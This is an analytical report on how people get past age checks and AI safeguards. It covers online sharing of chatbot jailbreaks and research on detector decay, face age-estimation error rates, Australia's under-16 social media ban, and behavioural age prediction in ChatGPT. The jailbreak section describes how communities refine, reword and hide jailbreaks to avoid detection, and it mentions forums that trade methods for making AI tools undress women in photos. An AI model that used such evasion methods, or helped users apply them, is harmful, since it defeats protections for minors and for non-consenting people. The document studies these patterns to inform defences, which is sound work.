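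The phone phreaks of the 1960s had ways to reduce the skill that phreaking required. Nansen and colleagues recount that a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the tone that opened a free line, and that newsletters gave technical tips to readers who had never met a phreak.

### Shared jailbreaks

A jailbreak for an AI model can spread more easily than most tricks for getting past an age check, because it is often text that anyone can copy and the same model serves millions of people. Early in 2023 a website called Jailbreak Chat let visitors submit jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Its founder told Fortune (2023) that getting an answer the model would otherwise refuse was like unlocking the next level of a video game. The Australian teenagers had similar fun, but the votes on Jailbreak Chat also separated the methods that worked from those that didn't,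 which playground rumour does badly.

The most detailed record of this sharing is now three years old. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, shared by 803 user accounts. Most of these accounts (79%) had shared a jailbreak only once. Twenty-eight accounts shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each, and the most prolific refined and posted 36 over 250 days.

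Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine variants, and these typically came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread and adapt the jailbreaks that work and drop the rest. That seems likely, but wide sharing also creates more copies to find, which may explain part of the longer measured lifespan.

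New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later, but some users didn't want theirs to spread. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, because its users had asked each other to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection. Secrecy limited the number of users but also made the developer less likely to notice the jailbreaks. A child who tells only her best friend about a gap in an age check faces the same trade-off.

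After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 48% to as much as 86%. The update had blocked particular wordings better than the ideas behind them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these rates are a poor guide to how often jailbreaks work today.

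Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, used data from the same period to measure how quickly a defence goes out of date. They trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With the detector set to wrongly flag only one harmless request in a thousand, weekly retraining on its own past judgements, without new human labels, cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3%.

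Weekly retraining worked because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones, and Piet and colleagues warn that it fails against a completely new kind. They also estimated many of the jailbreaks' popularity from votes on Jailbreak Chat, which may not match how often people used them. Still, a separate detector that a company can update weekly can keep up with jailbreaks that spread gradually much better than the model's own safety training, which they say is often months behind.

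Reddit's main jailbreak forum grew from about 13,500 members in Shen and colleagues' data to more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). Membership is a loose measure because it includes people who only read. After the ban, members moved to Discord servers and elsewhere, which makes it harder for developers to watch what they share.

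The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, described what was probably the same forum as a hub for methods of making AI tools undress women in photographs. In similar communities, members take on different roles. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of forums that help people make sexual images of others without their consent, found that image makers and "educators" who share know-how dominated a thread on 4chan. On Reddit, promoters mostly advertised commercial tools. Buyers of these tools do not need to understand or use a jailbreak.

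Jailbreaking also happens well outside these forums. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults in June and July 2024, all of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused to give, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find something out. This definition of jailbreaking is broad, and would include someone who reworded a harmless medical question after an overcautious refusal.

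Most jailbreak attempts may take little skill. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats, drawing on more than two million chatbot conversations. They found mostly negligible differences in length, vocabulary, predictability and other measures of complexity. However, they counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a success if it rated the reply as toxic too. Under this definition, an exchange of insults would count as a successful jailbreak, while a polite request for dangerous instructions would be missed.

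Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that shared jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as other shared prompts. Both findings can be true because people post the elaborate prompts they are proud of and improvise simpler ones in private. Pasting a long prompt also takes no more skill than pasting a short one. Creo and colleagues worry that ordinary users could copy sophisticated methods published by researchers.

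Almost none of this evidence is about minors. Grosse and Ebert surveyed only adults, and neither Shen and colleagues nor Creo and colleagues break down their results by age. Some forum members are surely under 18, but nobody has counted them. Teenagers may well learn jailbreaks from friends, as they do ways to get past age checks, but BMG's figures on how they learn cover only age checks.

### What testers working alone miss

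Suppose a company asks 100 teenagers to try its new age check, each alone in a room for an hour, and one gets through. The company reports that the check stops 99% of them. In a network of 150 teenagers with the same ability, there is a 78% chance that at least one finds a way in. If that method is the reusable trick from the earlier example and everyone hears about it, 60% will try it and 70% of those will succeed, so 63 of the 150 (42%) will get past the check. The test correctly measured how often teenagers get through on their own, but not how often they get through once a method spreads.

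A teenager in a test session also lacks things she would have at home, such as an older brother, a spare account and last week's rumours. She leaves before she can learn that the platform restores closed accounts after three days. A single round of testing cannot show how a safeguard weakens over time. Piet and colleagues found that a detector that missed almost no jailbreaks in its first month missed one in eighteen by the end of the year.

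A more realistic test would recruit groups of friends, let them talk to each other, and run for several weeks on a copy of the service with no harmful content behind the safeguard. The company would record when each method first appeared, how many of the group had adopted it a week later, and how long staff took to notice and fix the gap. It should then let the same friends try again, since they will know the old method and may need only a small change to make it work.

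## Age checks by face, document and account

Few of the children in the British and Australian surveys had to get past a strong age check. Such a check has several steps. Once something triggers it, the user submits evidence, and software tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. If the evidence is a face, a model estimates an age and the platform compares it with a threshold. Users who fail can appeal, and those who pass may face another check later. A weakness at any of these steps can let a child through, however good the face model is.

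### What triggers a check

A platform can check every user's age at sign-up, or check only users whose age it has reason to doubt. The second approach spares most adults a face scan, but it misses children who don't arouse suspicion.

*Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a July 2026 test by KJR, a Melbourne testing firm that had worked on the Australian government's trial of age-check technology. KJR's testers opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms that the ban covers. They declared an age of 16 each time, and none of the platforms asked for proof. The testers blamed the first stage of vetting, in which a platform estimates a user's rough age band from their activity and picks out likely minors for a closer check.

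A new account has little activity from which to infer age, so the test cannot show how long a real 15-year-old's account would have lasted. It might have lasted a long time. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the Australian regulator's March compliance update, found that some platforms' inference models took months to flag an account with high confidence, and that other platforms did not use inference for this purpose. Children who want to get in are also likely to declare an age of exactly 16, so that alone would be a sensible trigger for a check.

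When a child entered a birth date that made her under 16, some platforms blocked her for only a few hours, so she could return the next day and enter an earlier date. At least one platform invited users who had declared an age under 16 to take an age check if they had entered it wrongly. It said it wanted to avoid removing people who were old enough. eSafety thought it obvious that many children would try the check, and that a face scan would wrongly pass many of the 14- and 15-year-olds among them.

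A parent's report should be a good trigger for an age check, because the parent knows the child's age. But some platforms demanded proof that the person reporting was the parent, such as a lawyer's letter, even where they asked for less proof from someone claiming to be a parent and vouching that the child was 16. Others had moderators look through the account for signs of a young user, and left it open without an age check if they found none.

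eSafety itself holds back one kind of report. When a child complains to it about bullying or the misuse of intimate images, it does not tell the platform that the account holder is under 16, because children who feared losing their accounts might stop asking for help.

### The evidence and the live person

A face check needs only a camera. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, ran a trial for the Australian government in which half of the estimates took 40 seconds or less and nobody had to show a document. Not needing a document matters for younger people, recent migrants and First Nations Australians, who are less likely to hold official ID, according to the scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025).

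A document gives a date of birth, so the service does not have to estimate the user's age. It still has to check that the document is genuine and belongs to the user. It can compare the photo on the document with a live selfie. Without that comparison, it knows only that the user has an adult's document, which a young person may be able to take from a parent's wallet.

Even a careful document check confirms who is using an account only at the time of the check. For pornography and some other material, German regulators require a system that reliably identifies the user and then authenticates them again at each visit, according to Lueks and colleagues. This makes it harder for a young person to use an account that an adult set up and handed over, though a willing adult can still help them at every visit.

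A liveness test checks whether the camera is seeing a living person rather than a photograph, a screen or a mask. Vendors also have to guard against injection attacks, in which fake video reaches the software without passing through the camera. Ten of the vendors in the Australian trial let their customers choose how strict the liveness test is. A stricter setting stops more fakes but also turns away more real people with poor cameras or bad light.

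A liveness test checks that a live person is in front of the camera, but not that this person owns the account. The 16-year-old who scanned his face for his little sister would correctly pass any such test. The boy with the drawn-on moustache would also pass, leaving only the age estimate to stop him.

### How far off the estimates are

Developers train an age-estimation model on photographs of people whose ages they know. They usually report its accuracy as the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true age, regardless of direction. If a model estimates that a 15-year-old is 18 and an 18-year-old is 17, the errors are three years and one year, and the mean absolute error is two years.

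The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of age-estimation algorithms that developers anywhere can enter. The August 2025 edition of its results, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), covers 33 algorithms. On photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds taken in immigration offices, the mean absolute error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

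Picture quality also affects accuracy. In that edition, the newest algorithm from Yoti, a British age-check company, was off by 2.4 years on police mugshots and 4.3 years on webcam photographs taken at the US border, where people often look away from the camera and the contrast is lower. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test live sessions in which a user can try again, or the effect of disguises and cosmetics, so their results describe people who are not trying to fool the camera.

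Mean absolute error is also a poor measure of how many minors pass, because it treats guesses that are too young the same as guesses that are too old. The Australian trial measured passes directly, and the table shows how often six vendors' systems judged a person to be at least 16.

| True age | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
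| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 21 and over | 99% |

The models' mean absolute error was between about two and three years at every age, so their estimates were not much worse for 15-year-olds than for other ages. But an estimate that is two years too high puts a 15-year-old over the limit, while an 11-year-old would still be well under it, so wrong decisions are concentrated among people just below the limit.

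A model that overestimated ages as often as it underestimated them would pass fewer than half of all 15-year-olds. These systems passed 73%, so they must have tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. A vendor could correct some of this bias by recalibrating the model, and a platform could compensate for it by raising the threshold.

Most of the people in these tests were school students, and the rest were "mystery shoppers" the trial recruited. The results make the industry look somewhat better than it is, because the Age Check Certification Scheme left out two vendors that did consistently badly at this age limit, saying they would unfairly skew the figures. The scheme's report also gives conflicting figures for how often the systems wrongly turned away people who were old enough: 13.9% for 16-year-olds and 8.7% for 17-year-olds in its table, but 8.5% and 2.6% in its text.

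### What a safety margin costs

The usual remedy is a safety margin, which the trial calls a buffer. A service for over-18s might accept people whose estimated age is 21 or more, refuse those estimated to be under 15, and send everyone in between to another check, such as an ID document. Shops that sell alcohol do something similar when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID.

Suppose a model's age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the user's true age, with a standard deviation of three years (a mean absolute error of about 2.4 years). The table shows what happens as a service for over-18s raises the estimated age needed to pass.

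| Estimate needed | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail | 25-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16% | 37% | 25% | 1% |
| 21 | 2% | 9% | 63% | 9% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 95% | 50% |

With no margin, more than a third of 17-year-olds pass as adults. A seven-year margin stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but almost every 20-year-old fails too. Those adults are wrongly restricted unless the service offers another way to prove their age, usually a document. With a wide margin, most young adults therefore end up needing a document.

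Real algorithms do worse than this model. The next table gives the share of minors who passed in the NIST tests on immigration-office photographs, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Estimate needed | True age | Best algorithm | Median algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 25% |
| 25 | 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52% |
| 28 | 14 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |
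| 28 | 17 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 26% |

At a threshold of 25, even the best algorithm passed nearly five times as many 17-year-olds as the bell curve predicts, probably because real models make very large errors more often. The choice of algorithm also mattered more than three extra years of margin, since the best one let through fewer 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25 than the median one did at 28.

The averages hide large differences between groups, so a single threshold protects some children much better than others. At a threshold of 25, Yoti's newest algorithm in that edition passed 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17. An Innovatrics algorithm passed about 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. The Australian trial concluded that consistency between demographic groups was improving, but a Guardian analysis of its data cast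 doubt on its statement about bias, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trials statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

Vendors' own figures tend to look better. Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* reports Yoti's finding that its model correctly put 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds under 21. The other 0.7% would pass a threshold of 21, whereas NIST found a rate eight times as high for girls at the stricter threshold of 25. The two tests used different photographs and a different mix of people, so both results may be right. To learn its own error rate, a platform needs a test on pictures like the ones its users take.

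### Five tries instead of one

If an age check passes a minor 10% of the time and tries are independent, about 41% of minors who try five times will pass at least once (1 − 0.9⁵).

In practice, a minor's tries are correlated, because the light, angle, expression and camera focus change but the face stays the same. Suppose one minor in ten looks old enough to pass 82% of the time, and the other nine pass only 2% of the time. The average pass rate for a single try is still 10%.

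| Tries allowed | Minors who pass, if tries are independent | Minors who pass, if a few look much older |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 40% |

Under either assumption, allowing five tries instead of 20 cuts the share who get in by more than half. In the right-hand column, though, more than half of the minors who pass within five tries do so on the first, and no cap on retries will stop them. This column may also understate how much retries help a child, because she may change something between tries or fetch someone older, making a later try more likely to succeed than the first.

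eSafety found that some platforms let users repeat the same age check ten times or more, although good practice is to allow no more than five tries. SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches* described the chances as "limitless", which goes further than eSafety did. Some retries are necessary, because cameras fail and people blink. Several platforms adopted reasonable caps after eSafety raised the matter.

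A cap on tries also has to apply to the person, not just the account. De Silva reports in *Probe into tech giants for possible age ban breach* that some children opened new accounts straight after losing old ones. A new account may come with a fresh set of tries. Services could improve the check by averaging the estimates from several tries instead of accepting the first one that passes. Extra tries would then cancel out some of the random error, whereas now they give the child more chances to benefit from it. Averaging would not help with a child whose age the model always estimates as 18.

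### Appeals and rechecks

A platform needs an appeal process for people whom the age check wrongly rejects, and children can use it too. If the appeal is another face scan, they get another chance to pass. Requiring a document makes the appeal much harder to abuse, but eligible people without ID may then be unable to regain access.

eSafety had received some complaints from people aged 16 or over who had lost access, but it saw no sign of a widespread problem on any platform. That is good news for those users. It also fits with lenient checks, since a platform that set a wide safety margin would turn away many 16- and 17-year-olds and should expect a lot of complaints.

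A recheck can catch a mistake only if it uses different evidence. eSafety gives the example of a fictional 15-year-old, Jo, who passes a face scan in December. A few weeks later Jo's father reports the account, and the platform agrees that Jo may be under 16 and asks for another check. Jo chooses the face scan again and passes. If Jo looks 17, more scans may give the same result. eSafety expects the platform to use a stronger method at this point, such as a check against a bank record or an ID document.

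Regulators and vendors call this a layered or "waterfall" approach. Most users have to do little, and only doubtful cases get the intrusive checks. Its weakness is that the platform must first notice which cases are doubtful, so it still depends on what triggers a check.

### What a platform gains from a weak gate

Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told Cyber Daily that the gaps in Australia were "not accidental" and reflected rational commercial behaviour under a law that leaves platforms much discretion. Platforms have a clear incentive to leave such gaps, but that does not prove they did so deliberately. eSafety cautioned that the poor practices it described were not yet enough to establish a breach. A platform that offers a face scan to a self-declared 15-year-old may be trying to keep a child as a user, or it may want to avoid excluding a 17-year-old who mistyped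 a birth date.

The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the middle of December 2025. By early March they had blocked roughly 310,000 more, including some that children had only tried to open. These figures count accounts rather than children, and some of the accounts may have been inactive. The AVP Association, the vendors' trade body, argued that the first wave of accounts belonged to children who had registered their real ages. The steep drop afterwards fits that explanation, because the platforms then had to find children who had lied about their ages.

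A larger maximum fine can make it unprofitable for a platform to let under-age users in. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform earns A$30 a year from each of 500,000 under-age accounts, or A$15 million in total, and expects a 20% chance of the maximum fine that year. If the maximum is A$49.5 million, the expected fine is A$9.9 million, which is less than the accounts earn. If the maximum is A$99 million, the expected fine is A$19.8 million, which is more than they earn. This calculation leaves out legal costs, reputation and the value of a teenager who stays on as an adult. The expected fine also depends as much on the chance of a fine as on its size, so doubling the maximum achieves little if the regulator rarely wins a case.

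The AVP Association has also said that "some" suspect the companies' leaders would accept the fines if other governments then saw the policy as a failure. Biometric Update's *Survey shows social media firms ignoring Australia’s minimum age law* quotes the remark, for which the association offers no evidence.

### App stores, better settings or more documents

Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, want app stores to check users' ages. Under Meta's proposal, the store would verify a teenager's age and get a parent's approval before the teenager could download an app. According to *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta complains that platforms are removing teenagers inconsistently and wants "a single reliable age signal" from the app store or operating system.

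With a shared age signal, a family would prove a child's age once instead of separately to each platform, and fewer companies would handle the evidence. A platform that checks strictly on its own may lose teenagers to a laxer rival, and a shared signal would remove that disadvantage. But it would also shift much of the cost and blame to Apple and Google. It would not by itself cover people who open a site in a browser, and a child using a parent's phone would be treated as the parent's age.

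The platforms' own conduct weakens their case. Apple already offers apps a tool that reports the age range associated with a device. eSafety found that some platforms had adopted it, while others had declined or were still deciding, including some that had argued for years that app stores should do more. A platform could use the age range now as one trigger among several, without waiting for a law that makes app stores responsible.

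Vendors say that the technology works and that platforms have deployed it badly. The AVP Association says Australia's problem is "not too much age assurance, it is too little". The 50-account test supports this, because inaccuracy can't explain a failure when nobody has to take the check. But the association goes further and claims the Australian trial showed that platforms should by now have closed the accounts of well over 90% of under-16s.

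The trial's results for face estimation do not support that figure. With the threshold set at 16, the systems passed 57% of 13- to 15-year-olds, weighting each year of age equally. A threshold of 19 or 20, with a document check as a fallback, would stop far more of them, and the trial recommends such a margin. Many 16- to 18-year-olds would then need a document or some other proof. Vendors also bear some responsibility for bad settings. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that they often gave customers too little guidance on how wide a margin to use and when to fall back on another method.

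Checking everyone's documents would avoid the estimation problem but greatly reduce privacy. If one user in twenty is under age, 19 eligible people have to identify themselves for every minor the check could catch. According to Lueks and colleagues, extensive document checks will usually be disproportionate for low-risk services under European data-protection law, though access to pornography can justify stronger checks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a platform must choose the least intrusive method when several work about equally well.

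An age token can reduce the intrusion. It is a digital statement from a trusted organisation that the holder is over a certain age, with no name attached, so the platform never sees the holder's document. Tokens can still be lent, and lending is harder to detect when the token reveals nothing about its holder. Lueks and colleagues also point out that a company that checks ages may legally need a parent's consent before it handles a young child's data, but it cannot know that it needs consent until it has checked the child's age.

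### Fines and the High Court

In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. To win a case, it has to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps. Showing that children still have accounts is not enough, because the test depends on the platform's systems as a whole. A court ultimately decides what is reasonable.

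The government responded in June with a bill to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would also let the regulator demand evidence such as board minutes and internal emails, and seek documents from age-check companies and app stores. These records could help establish whether a platform deliberately chose a weak setting.

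In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the regulator was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the same five services. Stanciuc noted that nobody had yet filed one. The platforms say they are complying, and Meta said in August that it had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. News reports in November gave different maximum fines. The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the higher figure, and ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave the lower one. Wells's remark about new powers suggests that at least part of the June package is now in force.

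The law itself is also being challenged in the High Court, where seven judges heard cases on 3 and 4 November from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Both argue that the ban breaches the implied freedom of political communication in Australia's constitution. Reddit also objects on privacy grounds and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms. Two 15-year-olds were originally plaintiffs in the rights group's case but withdrew because they risked having to pay legal costs. One of them, Noah Jones, has since turned 16, so the ban no longer applies to him.

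Reddit's lawyer told the court that the burden on young people's speech was out of proportion to the benefit of keeping them off social media. Stephen Lloyd, for the government, called the burden "indirect and modest". He said the law favours no viewpoint and children can still see some content without an account. He also said it was unclear whether non-compliance came from weak technology or from platforms' failure to use it, but that the law would help protect children either way.

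Widespread circumvention could help either side. If most under-16s are still on the platforms, the ban has restricted their speech less than its critics fear and protected them less than the government hoped. The court adjourned without setting a date for its ruling.

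## Guessing age from behaviour in AI chatbots

Age inference relies on evidence that builds up as people use a service, unlike a face or document check, and AI chatbots gather a lot of this evidence. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages so that it could move likely minors into a more restricted version. Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters that other users have created, had gone further two months earlier by ending open-ended chat for under-18s.

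### How OpenAI predicts age

New ChatGPT users first state their age. Those who say they are 13 to 17 go straight into ChatGPT for Teens, the teen version that OpenAI expanded and named in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). For everyone else, a model estimates whether the account belongs to a minor. If it probably does, OpenAI automatically moves the account into the teen version.

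OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which announced the January rollout, lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Neither page gives the weight of each signal. Biometric Update pointed out that YouTube infers age in the same way.

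OpenAI's policy is to apply the teen version when it is not confident about someone's age or has too little information. It announced this rule four months before the rollout in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), where it acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age.

An adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a minor gets an email and a prompt to verify their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once they have verified it, so adults who dislike having their habits analysed for this purpose can end it by giving Persona the selfie or ID it asks for.

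In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. Its help page now warns that age verification is not available to every account, although adults restricted by a new age prediction can still use it at any time. Limiting who can verify has some merit, given eSafety's worry that users who declared themselves minors would pass a face scan. But an adult who mistyped a birth date at sign-up may have trouble getting the restrictions lifted.

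An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly flags as a minor can still use it for most tasks. A mistake is more disruptive on a service that excludes under-18s altogether, such as Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and restores them if the user passes an age check, so a wrongly flagged adult cannot use their account until they verify their age. OpenAI can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence than Anthropic can.

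### Why a false birth date is not enough

A child can type a false birth date in seconds, but to mislead a system that guesses age from behaviour, they would have to imitate an adult's habits for as long as they used the account. The birth date is one signal among several, and a prediction can override it, according to OpenAI's help page.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that one user in ten is a minor, and that a certain mix of school topics and after-school activity is eight times as common among minors as among adults. Suppose also that 60% of minors and 99% of adults state an adult age. Among users who show that mix and say they are adults, the share who are minors is:

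(10 × 8 × 0.6) ÷ (10 × 8 × 0.6 + 90 × 1 × 0.99) ≈ 35%

If the model ignored stated age, the share would be 47%, so a false date helps the child pass as an adult but does not guarantee it. It helps less as lying becomes more common. If 90% of minors gave an adult age, the share would be 45%, because a stated adult age would then be almost no evidence of the user's real age.

Behavioural signals of age are often ambiguous. Teachers and parents also ask about schoolwork, and a university student may keep much the same hours as a 17-year-old. It is also easier for a model to identify a 13-year-old as a minor than someone a month short of 18, whose habits will hardly change when they turn 18.

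### Why many restricted accounts belong to adults

Most ChatGPT users are adults, so even a low error rate among them produces many mistakes. In an illustrative example that doesn't use OpenAI's figures, 100,000 of 1,000,000 users are minors, and the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Moved to the teen version | 90,000 | 45,000 |
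| Left in the adult version | 10,000 | 855,000 |

The system correctly classifies 90% of minors and 95% of adults, yet one in three restricted accounts belongs to an adult (45,000 of 135,000). This proportion depends heavily on what share of users are minors. If only 5% were minors, the same system would restrict 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, so more than half of the restricted accounts would belong to adults.

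Appeals correct many of these mistakes but add some new ones. If 10% of the caught minors pass the adult appeal, 9,000 return to the adult version, and the number of missed minors rises from 10,000 to 19,000. If 80% of the wrongly restricted adults (36,000) also appeal and pass, one in five of the accounts that Persona confirms as adult would belong to a minor.

Those 9,000 minors would be hard to find again, because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after a successful verification. A single selfie check that wrongly passes a minor therefore overrides months of behavioural evidence. OpenAI could keep running the model and ask for a document when its prediction conflicts with the selfie result. But it would then have to keep analysing people who had verified their age partly to stop that analysis.

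Defaulting to the teen version misclassifies fewer minors as adults but more adults as minors. For example, a hypothetical, more cautious setting might catch 97% of minors but also flag 15% of adults as minors.

| | Original setting | More cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors missed by the model | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Minors who pass the appeal | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| Total missed minors | 19,000 | 12,700 |
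| Wrongly restricted adults, before appeals | 45,000 | 135,000 |

The cautious setting cuts the total number of missed minors by a third but triples the number of adults who have to prove their age. Under this setting, about three-quarters of the minors who still get the adult version get it by appealing, so improving the appeal would do more good than making the model stricter.

### Reported errors and the one-week test

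The most widely repeated error rate for OpenAI's system is 12%, the share of minors it had been misclassifying as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026. Futurism attributes the figure to inside sources. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that this was the rate "at one point", and that ChatGPT had around 100 million teenage users a week. If the rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have had the adult version.

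The 12% is hard to interpret without the rate at which the system wrongly flagged adults at the same setting, because a system that treated everyone as a minor would miss no minors. The press reports also do not state how OpenAI established the true ages of the people it tested, or how long those people had held their accounts.

Researchers outside the company have tested the system on a small scale. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them places. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to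 the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13.

The chatbot took the stated age into account in its replies. Fowler's article about the same test, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), quotes one reply that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The model writing the replies had the stated age, but the system that sets the account's age category did not act on it. Common Sense Media warns that a parent who sees replies like this may assume the teen protections are on.

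One sentence may not justify reclassifying an account, since the user might be writing a story, asking on behalf of a daughter or joking. But OpenAI says it chooses the teen version when it is unsure, and it should be unsure about someone who registered as 19 and repeatedly says she is 13. Asking for a selfie at that point would inconvenience a real adult only slightly.

These results look much worse than a 12% miss rate, which would lead the system to miss three out of three minors less than 0.2% of the time if the misses were independent. But the accounts were not independent, since the same team followed similar scripts. They were probably also new, while the 12% may describe accounts with months of history. The testers were also imitating children and sent more than 140 prompts a day between them, so their patterns of use may not have looked like a child's.

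A week is also a short time for this kind of system, since some social media platforms in Australia took months to flag an account. The test is good evidence that a child who gives a false age can use the adult version for at least a week, but it can't show whether OpenAI would have caught the accounts by Christmas. Fowler objects that seven days is already a long time for a child to go without the protections, and argues that OpenAI should identify teenagers faster or check ages more strictly before giving access.

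The accounts also indicate that OpenAI initially accepts a new user's stated adult age. A strict reading of its default policy would put every new user in the teen version until enough evidence about their age had built up. OpenAI would then have to restrict or check millions of new adult users. It also has a commercial reason to avoid this, because it does not show advertisements in ChatGPT for Teens.

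Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it can show that the product is safe for them. The problem the group's testers found would remain, because OpenAI would still have to work out which users were under 18, and those who had lied about their age would be the hardest to find.

### Expected weaknesses that nobody has measured

A new account has no history, and the one-week test suggests that a child who opens one gets some time in the adult version. The evidence for other ways around the system is weaker.

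A user who stays logged out has no account for OpenAI to classify. On the day of the August launch, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed questions for future testing, including how well OpenAI detects logged-out teenagers and whether one who is stuck on homework could log out to get the answer. Common Sense Media's later assessment answered another of the questions, about false ages, but its one-week test used registered accounts.

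A child might also change their behaviour to seem older. In theory this should be difficult, because many of the signals come from things the child wants to do. Avoiding all mention of school would mean giving up help with homework, and staying away in the afternoon would mean losing the hours when they are free. But a child only has to look enough like a young adult to stay below the threshold, and a 17-year-old's behaviour is already close to a young adult's.

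A child using a parent's account is even harder to detect. Once the parent has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on the account, so a child who borrows it should never be switched to the teen version. This follows from OpenAI's description of the system, but no published test has confirmed it.

In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its wellbeing advisers on a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversation. According to The Decoder, they unanimously objected, arguing among other things that minors would inevitably find ways past the protections. The advisers were not reporting a test, but experience with other age checks makes their forecast reasonable. The acceptable miss rate depends on what the adult version offers. Missing 12% of minors matters more if that version includes erotica than if it differs only slightly from the teen one. OpenAI postponed adult mode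 in March.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes an earlier test by the Family Online Safety Institute that also found weaknesses in age assurance. The test dates from November 2025, before age prediction began, so it cannot show how well prediction works.

### Character.AI removes the feature

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit in stages, as Fortune (2025) reported. The decision affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

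Several families had sued Character.AI over harm to their children. In its statement, the company cited regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the worry is that teenagers spend hours in intimate conversation with an artificial friend, filtering out sexual and violent content leaves most of the problem in place.

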